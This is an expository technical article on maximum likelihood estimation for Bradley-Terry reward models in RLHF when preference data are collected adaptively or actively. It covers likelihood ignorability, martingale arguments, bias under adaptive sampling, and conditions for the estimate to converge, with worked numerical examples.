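# Maximum likelihood estimation on actively collected data: refitting, batch updates and the evaluation of reward models

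## What is estimated, and what changes when the model chooses its data?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores each response, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is usually trained by maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameter value that makes the annotators' choices most probable. Statisticians know a great deal about how this method behaves when the comparisons are fixed in advance.

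Human answers are expensive, and many comparisons barely improve the reward model. Researchers have therefore begun to use the current reward model to help choose the annotator's next comparison. Each estimate then affects the data used for the next one, so the observations no longer have the independence that many textbook guarantees assume. Anyone who collects data this way needs to know which guarantees still hold, whether they must refit the model to all the data in every round, and how to test the result.

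### A reward model with known features

Take a prompt x with two responses, a and b. The simplest useful reward model is linear:

r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a)

Here φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response together, and θ is a list of d weights. The features usually come from a language model with its last layer removed. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,096 features from the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the features are fixed, only the weights need to be estimated. In practice, training a reward model often changes the features too, so the linear case is a simplification, but nearly all the theory starts from it.

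The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to answers. It assumes that the chance of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

If a and b have equal rewards, the probability that a is preferred is one half, and if a's reward is higher by 2, it is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it, and comparisons can't reveal that constant. With z = φ(x, a) − φ(x, b) as the feature difference, the probability is σ(θ·z). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that fitting the reward model is then logistic regression on feature differences.

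Let yᵢ be 1 if the annotator prefers a in query i and 0 if the annotator prefers b, and let pᵢ = σ(θ·zᵢ). The log-likelihood of n answers is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

and the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ is the θ that makes it largest. (The formula keeps this form under adaptive collection, because a selection rule that uses only the history and independent randomness adds no factor containing θ.) Its gradient, the score, is

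s(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) zᵢ

Each answer adds a multiple of its feature difference to the score (the gradient of the log-likelihood), and the multiple is larger when the answer is less probable under the current weights. At an interior maximum, these contributions sum to zero.

How precisely the answers pin down θ depends on the Fisher information:

I(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Without the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the sum is the design matrix V, which records only the directions that the queries cover. The factor is the variance of the answer. It peaks at 0.25 when either response is equally likely to be preferred and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes certain. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a query with a nearly certain outcome to a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which teaches us little about either player.

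### Three comparisons worked through

Suppose the two features are accuracy and clarity, with true weights θ₀ = (2, 1), so one point of accuracy is worth two of clarity. An annotator answers three queries. The last three numerical columns are calculated from the true weights.

| Query | z (accuracy, clarity) | Annotator's choice | Reward difference | Chance of choosing a | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
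| 1 | (1, −2) | b | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | b | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | a | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |

The likelihood of these answers at the true weights is 0.500 × 0.269 × 0.993, or 0.134, and the log-likelihood is −2.01. The score there is (−0.49, 0.28), which isn't zero, so some other weights must fit better. The likelihood is highest at about θ̂ = (0.54, 0.76), where it is 0.200. This estimate is far from the true weights because it is based on only three answers, one of which was unlikely.

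The information matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, are

- query 1: [0.250, −0.500; −0.500, 1.000]
- query 2: [0, 0; 0, 0.197]
- query 3: [0.027, 0.013; 0.013, 0.007]

and their sum is [0.277, −0.487; −0.487, 1.203]. The feature differences in queries 1 and 3 are equally long, yet query 1 carries about 38 times as much information, purely because its answer is a coin toss.

Suppose an algorithm chooses a fourth query by repeating one of these three. A common criterion, D-optimality, picks the query that makes the determinant of the total information largest, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Under the true weights, repeating query 1 would raise the determinant from 0.096 to 0.187, while repeating query 3 would raise it only to 0.143. But the algorithm has only the estimate θ̂, under which the answer to query 3 looks much less certain (0.86 instead of 0.993). Repeating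 query 3 now gives the larger determinant, 1.42 to 1.36, so the algorithm chooses it. Earlier answers affect this choice only through θ̂, so different answers would have produced a different estimate and could have led to a different query.

### The collection loop

Put into a routine, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fit the reward model to the history, meaning all queries and answers so far.
2. Use the fit to choose a batch of new queries.
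3. Obtain the annotators' answers.
4. Add them to the history and update the estimate.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version with batches of one. Its algorithm searches all prompts and response pairs for the reward difference that is most uncertain under the current fit. Shen and colleagues used batches of 125 to 1,000. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed candidate pairs from ten stored responses per prompt, selected a batch and retrained the model. An existing reward model was used in place of a human annotator.

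Step 4 can be done in several ways. A full refit maximises the likelihood of all data gathered so far. An incremental update changes the current estimate using only the new batch and a fixed-size summary of the past. A latest-batch fit uses only the newest batch. Das and colleagues refit in full, whereas Li and colleagues designed an incremental update to avoid rereading old data.

### Where the queries come from

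With a fixed dataset, prompts and responses come from distributions that the answers cannot influence, so there is no feedback loop. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies this setting, where the theory is cleanest.

Many developers instead sample responses from the latest policy, the rule that produces responses, which here is the language model itself. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a cycle of training the reward model, updating the policy to score well on it, and sampling new pairs of responses from the updated policy. The paper calls this sampling passive because it relies on the policy's own randomness and nobody looks for informative pairs. That label can mislead in a statistical analysis, because the collection is still adaptive even though it isn't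 active. The queries depend on earlier answers, which were used to train the reward model and, through it, the policy that generates the new responses.

Active collection adds a search for informative queries, and which queries are informative depends on the goal. D-optimality is a criterion for estimating the weights as a whole. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a related Bayesian criterion, choosing the query whose answer has the highest mutual information with the parameters. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to criteria based only on the amount of uncertainty. Their goal is to rank every pair correctly. For that goal, a reward difference needs more answers if its confidence interval straddles zero, even if the interval is narrow, and needs no more if the interval lies entirely above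 zero, even if it is wide.

How much the source of the queries can matter is visible in an experiment at Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a language model with nine billion parameters in four ways:

- offline, with all responses from the initial policy
- periodically, with a fresh policy every 400 batches of 64 queries and a new fit to all the data
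- online, with small updates after every batch and a random pair from sixteen sampled responses
- online with active selection, sending the annotator the pair on which 100 versions of the reward model's final layers disagreed most

The active version needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the result offline training reached with 200,000. Selection can't explain all of this difference, because the two methods also used different update rules. The annotator was a simulator that drew its answers from a Bradley-Terry model, so the answers were guaranteed to satisfy an assumption that real people may violate.

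### Four guarantees that are easy to confuse

A claim that an estimator "works" on actively collected data can mean at least four things, and proving one often does not help prove the others.

Convergence to the true parameter, or consistency, means that the probability that θ̂ lies within any fixed distance of θ₀ approaches one as the answers accumulate. It does not imply any particular rate of convergence or guarantee that the estimate from the dataset at hand is close to θ₀.

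A 95% confidence interval for a quantity such as the reward difference between two responses has correct coverage if it contains the true value in 95% of repetitions of the entire procedure, including data collection. The standard interval assumes that, in large samples, θ̂ is approximately normal around θ₀, with the inverse of the Fisher information as its covariance. An estimate can converge without being approximately normal, and the standard interval may then miss the true value more than 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe valid inference under adaptive collection, uneven prompts and differing annotators as "largely open".

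An error bound at a finite sample size holds for the n answers actually in hand. Zhu and colleagues prove one which, apart from details of regularisation, has the form

√( (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ (V/n) (θ̂ − θ₀) ) ≤ C κ √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is an unspecified constant. The curvature constant κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences allowed. If differences as large as the 5 in query 3 can occur, κ is already about 150. One can turn such a bound into an interval, but usually a very wide one, whose real coverage may be far above the nominal figure. The matrix V on the left matters too: the bound controls the error only in directions that the queries cover. And this bound takes the queries as given in advance, as does the confidence interval on which Zhao and Jun build. Das and colleagues needed a version for queries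 that depend on earlier answers, and proved one.

The remaining guarantee is about the policy. For a policy π that picks one response per prompt, the suboptimality gap is

SubOpt(π) = average over prompts of [ r(x, best response) − r(x, π(x)) ]

with r the true reward. A good error bound doesn't ensure a small gap. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which their bound holds, yet the policy that picks the highest estimated reward falls short by at least 0.1 on average, for every sample size above one. Picking the maximum favours responses whose reward the model overestimates, and the worst overestimates tend to sit where comparisons are rare. Their remedy is to subtract a margin for uncertainty before picking.

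Das and colleagues give a different example, this time against choosing prompts uniformly at random. All prompts but one have the same feature difference. If the sample misses the remaining prompt, as it very probably does when prompts far outnumber queries, the fitted model can rank that prompt's two responses in the wrong order. The gap for their active algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T queries, but they measure the gap on the worst prompt. Averaged over all N prompts, the loss in their example would be log(N − 1)/N, which is negligible when N is large. The strength of this argument for active selection therefore depends on whether one bad prompt in a very large pool matters.

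A small gap does not prove that a reward model is good. Zhao and Jun note that a model may identify the best of three responses, and so have no gap, yet rank the other two wrongly. They consider this a defect of the measure, since a reward model should grade all responses. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, deliberately accept this limitation. Their method concentrates its queries on the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy, and they bound regret, the total shortfall accumulated during data collection.

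## Is the ordinary likelihood still correct?

The ordinary likelihood is still correct if the collection procedure meets three conditions. The log-likelihood ℓ(θ) then needs no term for the choice of queries. Even so, the estimate that maximises it can be too low or too high on average, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether that matters.

### Why the selection rule drops out

Write qᵢ for the i-th query and Hᵢ₋₁ for the history before it. The algorithm picks qᵢ with some probability g(qᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁), and the annotator then gives the answer yᵢ with probability P(yᵢ | qᵢ, θ). Multiplying these probabilities in the order of events gives the joint probability of everything recorded:

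P(all queries and answers | θ) = Πᵢ g(qᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | qᵢ, θ)

The logarithm of the second product is ℓ(θ). The first product doesn't contain θ, so its logarithm moves the whole curve up or down without moving the peak. The maximiser θ̂ is therefore the same as if someone had fixed these queries in advance. Finding it doesn't require knowing g, which is awkward to calculate when an algorithm draws 500 prompts at random and then selects a batch from them.

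Given the recorded answers, the selection rule does not depend on the true parameter. D-optimality ranks queries by their information at the current estimate θ̂, which is computed from those answers. After the answers b, b, a in the three-query example, the algorithm repeats query 3 with probability one, whatever the true weights are.

*Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) builds its theory on this set-up. The choice of each experiment depends only on past data, each outcome depends only on the parameter and the chosen experiment, and the estimator maximises the plain sum of the outcomes' log-probabilities. The applications include ranking items from Bradley-Terry comparisons and computerised tests that pick the next question from a student's earlier answers.

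Work on missing data reached the same conclusion much earlier. The answers an annotator could have given but was never asked for are missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave conditions under which an analyst who relies on the likelihood may ignore the process that hides data. The data must be "missing at random", which here means that, given the collected answers, the values of the missing answers have no influence on which answers are missing. The parameters of the hiding process must also be distinct from θ. An algorithm that selects queries using only the answers already collected, and whose settings have no built-in link to θ, meets both conditions, and statisticians call its selection process ignorable.

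### The score is a martingale

The factorisation shows that θ̂ maximises the right function, but not how θ̂ behaves. The textbook analysis of its behaviour assumes that the score is a sum of independent terms. Adaptive collection makes the terms dependent, because the fourth feature difference z₄, for example, depends on the first three answers. At the true parameter, each term still has mean zero given the earlier data, which is nearly as useful as independence.

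Evaluate the score at the true weights θ₀. The n-th answer changes it by (yₙ − pₙ)zₙ. Given the history and the query, zₙ is a known vector and yₙ has mean pₙ, so

E[ sₙ | Hₙ₋₁, qₙ ] = sₙ₋₁ + (E[yₙ | qₙ] − pₙ) zₙ = sₙ₋₁

A martingale is a running total whose expected next value equals its present value. The standard example is a gambler's total winnings in a fair game. The gambler can use all earlier results to choose each bet and still can't expect to gain. In query 2, the annotator picks a with probability 0.731, which raises the clarity component of the score by 0.269, and picks b with probability 0.269, which lowers it by 0.731. The expected change is therefore zero, whatever led the algorithm to choose that query.

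The score at θ₀ therefore has mean zero after any fixed number of queries. Each query's contribution to the score has mean zero given all earlier ones, so the contributions are uncorrelated. The covariance matrix of the score is then the average of Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ over the query sequences the procedure could have produced.

*Asymptotic Inference from Sequential Design in a Nonlinear Situation* (Wu, 1985) uses this structure to build a large-sample theory for linear regression. Each design point is a function of past data, so the sum of design points times errors is a martingale, and martingale limit theorems can replace the usual ones for independent data. The martingale theorems also require the queries to keep supplying information in every direction, which a selection rule may fail to do.

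### What can break it

The argument used three assumptions:

- The selection of a query uses only the recorded history and randomness that is independent of the answers.
- The distribution of an answer depends on the query and θ, and not on why or when the algorithm asked.
- Every answer enters the likelihood, whatever its content.

An unlogged pilot study breaks the assumption about selection. Suppose a team shows candidate pairs to some annotators, keeps the pairs that divided opinion, and deletes the pilot answers. Pairs with similar rewards divide opinion more often, so the choice of pairs carries information about θ, and the likelihood omits a factor that depends on θ. If new annotators answer the remaining pairs independently, the team only loses information, because each answer still has mean pᵢ given the query and the score is still a martingale. If the same annotators repeat their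 pilot answers, those answers depend on the selection, which distorts the estimate.

The assumption about answers fails when annotators' standards drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, all of which can change during a long project. In query 1, for example, the two responses have equal rewards under the weights (2, 1). If annotators come to value accuracy more, so that the weights become (3, 1), the difference in rewards rises to 1 and the chance of choosing a rises from 50% to 73%. The estimate then depends on when the algorithm asks the query. Based on answers to this query alone, the estimated difference settles near 0.19 if one fifth of the answers come after the change, and near 0.78 if four fifths do.

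Differences between annotators cause the same problem when a selection rule sends certain kinds of pairs to certain kinds of people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a single score that depends partly on the sampling scheme. Recording who answered can help correct this, because the model can then treat the annotator as part of the query. Liu and colleagues describe active methods that select the conversation and the annotator together. Recording the date can similarly help correct for drift, but the model must then describe how standards change.

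Teams often lose answers because of their content when they drop ties. Suppose an annotator perceives the true reward difference plus logistic noise, and reports a tie unless the perceived difference exceeds 1 in either direction. If ties weren't allowed, this annotator would follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For a true difference of 1, the annotator picks a 50% of the time, picks b 12% of the time and otherwise reports a tie. If the team deletes the ties, 81% of the remaining answers favour a, and the estimated difference is 1.43. Deleting ties doesn't bias the estimate in this way if they take answers from both sides in proportion, because the odds stay the same, but a team has to keep the ties and examine them to know whether they do.

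Filtering by agreement with the current model is worse, because it biases the estimate towards whatever the model already predicts. Suppose a team deletes half of the answers that contradict the model because it thinks they are probably mistakes. If the true difference is 1 and the model favours a, the estimate rises to 1.69. If the model wrongly favours b, the same filter lowers the estimate to 0.31. Skipping a *query* because the model is already confident does not cause this bias, since the algorithm makes that decision before it receives the answer.

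*Stopping rules and the likelihood function* (Lindsey, 1997) gives a small example of how such deletions can go undetected in the reported data. An experimenter reports one success and two failures, which suggests a success rate of 1/3. But the experimenter always ran four trials and left out the fourth if it failed. A report of three trials therefore means that the fourth failed, and the correct estimate is 1/4. By contrast, Lindsey accepts a rule that stops after three trials if the third fails and otherwise runs one more, because that decision uses only results that the experimenter reports.

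### A correct likelihood and a biased estimate

Suppose all three conditions hold, as when we toss a fair coin and toss it again only if the first toss gives heads. The maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is then the observed share of heads, just as it would be for a fixed number of tosses.

| Result | Probability | Share of heads | Heads minus half the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| tails | 1/2 | 0 | −0.5 |
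| heads, tails | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| heads, heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.375** | **0** |

The last column is the score at the true value, and its average is zero, as the martingale argument requires. The expected share of heads is nevertheless 0.375 and not 0.5. The score equals the number of tosses N times the error of the estimate. If N is fixed, one can divide by it and conclude that the error also averages zero. Here N is larger when the share is higher, so the division fails. Writing μ for the true mean and μ̂ for the observed one, the zero average of N(μ̂ − μ) rearranges to

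E[μ̂] − μ = −Cov(μ̂, N) / E[N]

For the coin this is −0.1875/1.5, or −0.125. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove the formula for any sampling rule and for experiments that stop at a data-dependent time. (In a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees a random result from the one it chose.)

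Pooling all the tosses from many repetitions would give the right answer, because longer runs would count for more. Kenward and Molenberghs (1998) report a simulation of this kind in *Likelihood Based Frequentist Inference When Data Are Missing at Random*. In each run they drew 100 observations with true mean zero, then another 100 only if the sum of the first 100 wasn't negative. Over 5,000 runs, the plain average of the estimates was −0.0203, while the average weighted by sample size was −0.0002.

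Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, explain why the error so often points downwards in bandits. An arm with a lucky start gets more samples, which pull its average back towards the truth, while an arm with an unlucky start gets fewer, so its average stays low. They prove that the sample mean of every arm is biased downwards or unbiased if a better record makes an arm more likely to be chosen and if an arm that isn't chosen has no influence on which other arm is. In their smallest example, an algorithm tosses two coins once each and then gives a third toss to whichever did better, with ties going to coin 1. The bias of coin 1 is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂, which is −0.0625 for two fair coins. If coin 1 is fair and coin 2 always lands heads, coin 1 gets a second toss exactly when its first was heads, and its bias is −0.125, as in the table.

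Shin and colleagues consider the title of that paper misleading for practitioners, because the result covers only an arm and a time fixed in advance. If an experimenter alternates between two fair coins and stops at the first heads from coin 1, the expected share of heads for coin 1 is about 0.69. Reporting whichever arm looks best also biases the result upwards. For one popular algorithm that samples, stops and picks a winner adaptively, they prove that the winner's average is too high overall. Anyone who trains a policy to pick the highest-scoring response faces the same upward bias from selection, even if the collection rule by itself would push estimates down.

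Active collection for a reward model usually favours uncertain comparisons over high averages, so neither result establishes the direction of its bias. A small example suggests one possible direction. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 70% of the time, and we ask about the pair twice, then a third time only if the first two answers disagree. The expected share of answers favouring a is 72.8%. The data exaggerate the preference because we stop asking when the first two answers agree, so no later answer can offset them. Zhao and Jun recommend rules of this general kind, which stop asking once a ranking looks settled.

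Adaptive collection adds to a bias that logistic regression weights already have in small samples, even when the queries are fixed. The estimates can also be infinite. In the coin example, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity after tails and plus infinity after two heads, so they have no average. Nie and colleagues can reduce the bias due to selection with an estimator that conditions on the choices made, but the analyst then needs to know the selection rule, which the ordinary likelihood doesn't require.

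### May the analyst forget how the data arose?

Whether 0.375 is a defect depends on what one wants from an estimate. Suppose the coin gave heads, then tails. The likelihood is p(1 − p), so the data support a heads probability of one half 1.33 times as strongly as one quarter. That ratio would be the same if someone had planned two tosses from the start. Direct likelihood inference uses only such ratios, computed from the observed data. Bias, standard errors and confidence levels describe what would happen if one repeated the whole procedure. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) stress in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that these quantities have no meaning until one imagines those repetitions.

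Berger and Wolpert, whom Lindsey quotes, defended the direct approach by describing an experimenter who dies without recording why the experiment stopped. They found it "unappealing to have to guess his stopping rule". Lindsey replies with the example of an experimenter who draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and stops only when the sample mean is a chosen number of standard errors from zero. This always happens if sampling continues long enough. At three standard errors, the likelihood of the observed mean is at least 90 times that of the true mean, even though the experimenter has reported every observation. Lindsey concludes that the strict form of the likelihood principle, under which the selection rule never matters, is questionable.

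From the beginning, Rubin distinguished likelihood inference from repeated-sampling inference. For repeated-sampling inference, the data must also be "observed at random", meaning that the values the analyst saw must not have influenced which values were seen. Adaptive collection deliberately violates this condition. Its selection rule is still ignorable for likelihood ratios, but Rubin's theorem does not justify treating the queries as fixed when calculating how estimates vary.

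Specialists in experimental design treated the question more practically. Ford and Silvey (1980), in *A Sequentially Constructed Design for Estimating a Non-Linear Parametric Function*, found in simulations that one could effectively ignore the sequential choice of design points. Ford, Titterington and Wu (1985), in *Inference and sequential design*, used a few simple examples to warn that results valid for fixed designs may fail in repeated sampling, though they allowed that the sequential element sometimes stops mattering in large samples. Wu explained that a second run of the experiment would choose different design points, so the same design cannot be repeated. Wu's martingale argument then justified the earlier simulation result for large samples. The two findings are compatible, and the warning applies to the coin example because it has at most two tosses.

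Much of the practical disagreement is about which information matrix to use. Kenward and Molenberghs simulated 1,000 people with a yes-or-no measurement at each of two visits. Half said yes at the first visit. Of these, 75% returned, against 25% of the others. If the calculation ignores why people returned, it splits the 500 second measurements evenly and assigns each group an information of 1,333. The correct values are 2,000 for those who first said yes and 667 for the others. Kenward and Molenberghs recommend the observed information, which comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the data actually collected. For the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, this is the sum Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ over the queries the algorithm asked, evaluated at θ̂. Using this sum, rather than an average over a planned mix of queries, avoids the mistake.

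Even so, the sum is random, because another run would have used different queries. In *Information in a Two-Stage Adaptive Optimal Design*, Lane, Yao and Flournoy studied an experiment whose second stage depends on the first. The likelihood has the same form as for a fixed design, but the estimate's distribution has a different form. With 100 subjects, 20 of them in the first stage, the usual formula had only about a 61% chance of coming within 10% of the true Fisher information. With 400 subjects, the chance was about 81%. Yet when they estimated precision from the data, the usual formula did almost as well as the alternatives, and they thought this should reassure practitioners.

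More recent work studies when the selection rule matters for repeated sampling, rather than whether it can. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (2024) separates settings in which adaptivity "washes away" from settings in which it persists throughout the experiment and requires a different method. *Continuous time asymptotic representations for adaptive experiments* (2026) partly addresses the case of Berger and Wolpert's dead experimenter by constructing tests that keep their stated error rate under repeated sampling, whenever the experiment stops, even if the analyst doesn't know how the algorithm chose its samples.

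## When does the estimate converge to the truth?

The estimate converges to the true weights only if the queries keep supplying information about every weight. A score with mean zero at the true weights is not enough on its own. Adaptive collection raises the amount of information needed.

For any direction v of length one in the space of weights, vᵀVv is the sum of (v·zᵢ)² over all queries, where V is the design matrix. This sum is large if many comparisons differ along v. The smallest eigenvalue of V, λmin, is the sum in the least explored direction, and the largest, λmax, is the sum in the most explored one. If every comparison differs only in accuracy, λmin is zero and the weight on clarity cannot be estimated from any number of such comparisons.

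### Queries fixed in advance

For linear regression with a fixed design, the least-squares estimate converges to the truth if and only if λmin grows without limit. *Strong Consistency of Maximum Quasi-Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Models* (Chen, Hu and Ying, 1999) showed that, when the features are bounded, the same condition is sufficient for convergence in a wider family of models that includes logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley-Terry model.

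The features must be bounded. Suppose there is one feature with true weight 1, and the feature difference in query i is i. Then λmin grows very fast, but the later answers are almost certain, so the total Fisher information never exceeds about 1.64. Seven comparisons with a feature difference of 1 would supply more if both answers were equally likely. With positive probability, the first few answers are the less likely ones, all later answers are the expected ones, and the estimate stays below one half forever.

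### The condition for adaptive collection

Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, proved that least squares converges with probability one under adaptive collection if

λmin / log λmax → ∞

The smallest eigenvalue must outgrow the logarithm of the largest. The noise needs slightly more than a finite variance, which is automatic for comparisons because yᵢ − pᵢ always lies between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues extended the result to generalized linear models with bounded features, and gave the rate

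‖θ̂ − θ₀‖ = O( √( log λmax / λmin ) )

If no feature difference is longer than B, λmax is at most B²n, so it is enough for λmin to grow faster than log n. *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) uses this simplification in a setting where λmin grows as a power of n, which is much faster than necessary. The table applies the rate formula to different growth rates of λmin, with constants dropped.

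| λmin grows like | Condition met? | Rate at n = 10,000 | Rate at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | yes | 0.030 | 0.0037 |
| √n | yes | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| (log n)² | yes | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| log n | no | no guarantee | no guarantee |

In the third row the estimate converges, but a hundred times as much data reduces the error by less than a fifth. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't guarantee a small error with a limited amount of data.

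### Where the logarithm comes from

We can prove this in a few lines by slightly rearranging Chen and colleagues' argument. Let e = θ̂ − θ₀ be the error.

1. The score is zero at θ̂, so the score at the true weights equals Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ, where p̂ᵢ is the fitted probability.
2. Each difference p̂ᵢ − pᵢ is zᵢ·e times a slope of the logistic function, and that slope is at least 1/κ. Hence eᵀs(θ₀) ≥ eᵀVe/κ.
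3. Let Q = s(θ₀)ᵀV⁻¹s(θ₀), the squared size of the score measured against V. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, eᵀs(θ₀) is at most √(eᵀVe) × √Q.
4. Combining the two gives eᵀVe ≤ κ²Q. Since eᵀVe is at least λmin‖e‖², the error ‖e‖ is at most κ√(Q/λmin).

The argument so far holds however the queries were chosen, but the size of Q depends on that choice. With a fixed design, the average of Q is at most d/4 however many answers come in, so the error goes to zero if λmin grows without limit. Under adaptive collection, Q can grow, and Lai and Wei's main step is to show that it grows no faster than log λmax.

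Each new answer changes Q in two ways. Its noise adds an amount of order zᵀV⁻¹z, and these amounts can add up to the logarithm of the determinant of V. The answer also makes V larger, which shrinks the contribution of the earlier noise in proportion to (z·e)², the squared error of the current estimate on the new query. In linear regression with a fixed design and constant noise variance, the two effects cancel on average. If a selection rule keeps choosing queries where the current estimate happens to be right, the shrinkage disappears while the noise keeps accumulating.

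Choosing data adaptively can increase the error even with a single feature, where λmin and λmax are equal and convergence isn't in doubt. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) constructs a rule that decides at each step whether to take an observation. The rule uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes the largest deviations of a running average from its mean, to make the mean squared error of least squares larger than it would be under a fixed design.

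### A wrong line that the data never correct

Lai and Wei showed with an example that λmin → ∞ is no longer sufficient. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) writes it out for a straight line, y = θ₁ + θ₂u + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance one. The experimenter starts at u = 0 and then sets

next u = (average of earlier u) + c × (average of earlier ε)

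for some constant c. The average noise shrinks like 1/√n, so the points crowd together. Their total squared spread still grows without limit, but only like c² log n, while λmax grows like n. The ratio of λmin to log λmax settles at a constant, and the condition just fails.

The estimated slope converges to θ₂ − 1/c instead of the true slope, θ₂. If the true slope and c are both 1, the estimate converges to zero. The estimated intercept converges to θ₁ plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 1.28.

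At the average u, the fitted line's error equals the average noise. If the slope error is −1/c, moving right by c times the average noise changes the line's error by minus the average noise, which brings it to zero. The next observation is taken at this point, where the fitted line crosses the true one, so on average it agrees with the fitted line even though that line is wrong.

The rule uses the noise, which an experimenter can't observe without knowing θ₁ and θ₂. But an experimenter could guess the two parameters and use the deviations from that guess instead. This is a legitimate rule based on the history. When the guess is right, the estimate doesn't converge to the truth. The example is contrived, but it refutes any claim that λmin → ∞ is enough for convergence under every rule and every parameter value.

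### Dose-finding

Much more natural rules also crowd their queries together. In a toxicity study, suppose the chance of a response to dose u is σ(α + βu). Researchers often want the dose at which half the subjects respond, which is −α/β. A standard method lowers the dose after a response and raises it otherwise, in ever smaller steps:

uₙ₊₁ = uₙ − (h/n)(yₙ − ½)

The doses converge to the target, which is the purpose of the search, so nearly all observations come from nearly the same dose. These observations determine α + βu very well at that dose but provide little information about β alone.

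Whether the slope β can still be learned depends on the step size h. Chen and colleagues show that if h is below 2/β, λmin grows like n^(1 − hβ/2), which satisfies the condition. For β = 1 and h = 1 this is √n. If h is above 2/β, the search settles faster and λmin grows only like log n. The step size that locates the target dose most accurately in large samples is 4/β, which is too large to satisfy the condition for learning the slope. Gerencsér (1995), in *Slow stochastic approximation processes are good for estimating slope*, studied a continuous-time version and found that a slow search leaves enough variation to estimate the slope consistently.

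The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the estimate can converge even when the condition is violated. *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning* (Christopeit and Massmann, 2013) examines an economic model in which people forecast a variable, their forecast influences its value, and they correct the forecast in steps that shrink like 1/t. The recursion has the same form as the dose search. With fast learning, λmin grows only like the logarithm of the number of periods, as in Lai and Wei's example, yet the least-squares estimates converge to the truth with probability one. A team that finds the condition violated therefore needs another argument to establish convergence.

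### A reward model that stops asking about clarity

In this example, the reward model again has true weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, and the pool has two kinds of comparison. Accuracy pairs have a feature difference of (0.25, 0), so their true reward difference is 0.5. Clarity pairs have a feature difference of (0, 1), so theirs is 1. The algorithm uses uncertainty sampling, a popular rule that always queries the pair whose answer is least certain under the current estimate.

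Suppose the estimated accuracy weight is already close to its true value, and nine of the first ten clarity answers favour the clearer response. The estimated clarity weight is then log 9, or 2.20. Clarity pairs now look much more predictable than accuracy pairs, so the algorithm selects only accuracy pairs from then on. λmin stays at 10 and the clarity weight at 2.20, while λmax grows without limit. The reward model will keep scoring a response that is one point clearer and one point less accurate than another above it, although its true reward is lower by 1.

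The lock-in occurs whenever seven or more of the first ten answers favour clarity, which happens about 73% of the time. All three conditions for a correct likelihood hold throughout. The problem comes from the rule for selecting questions, which measures uncertainty about the answer instead of uncertainty about the weight.

Passive sampling can narrow in the same way. If the latest policy has learned to write every response equally clearly, random pairs of its responses differ only in accuracy, and new comparisons give no further information about the clarity weight.

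### Exploratory queries

The simplest remedy is to use some queries on the least explored direction. Wu noted that rules based on optimal design do not automatically satisfy the growth condition, and proposed occasionally switching to a rule that makes the smallest eigenvalue of V as large as possible. For a reward model, this means finding the eigenvector v for λmin and querying the pair with the largest (v·z)². In the example, the algorithm would return to querying clarity pairs.

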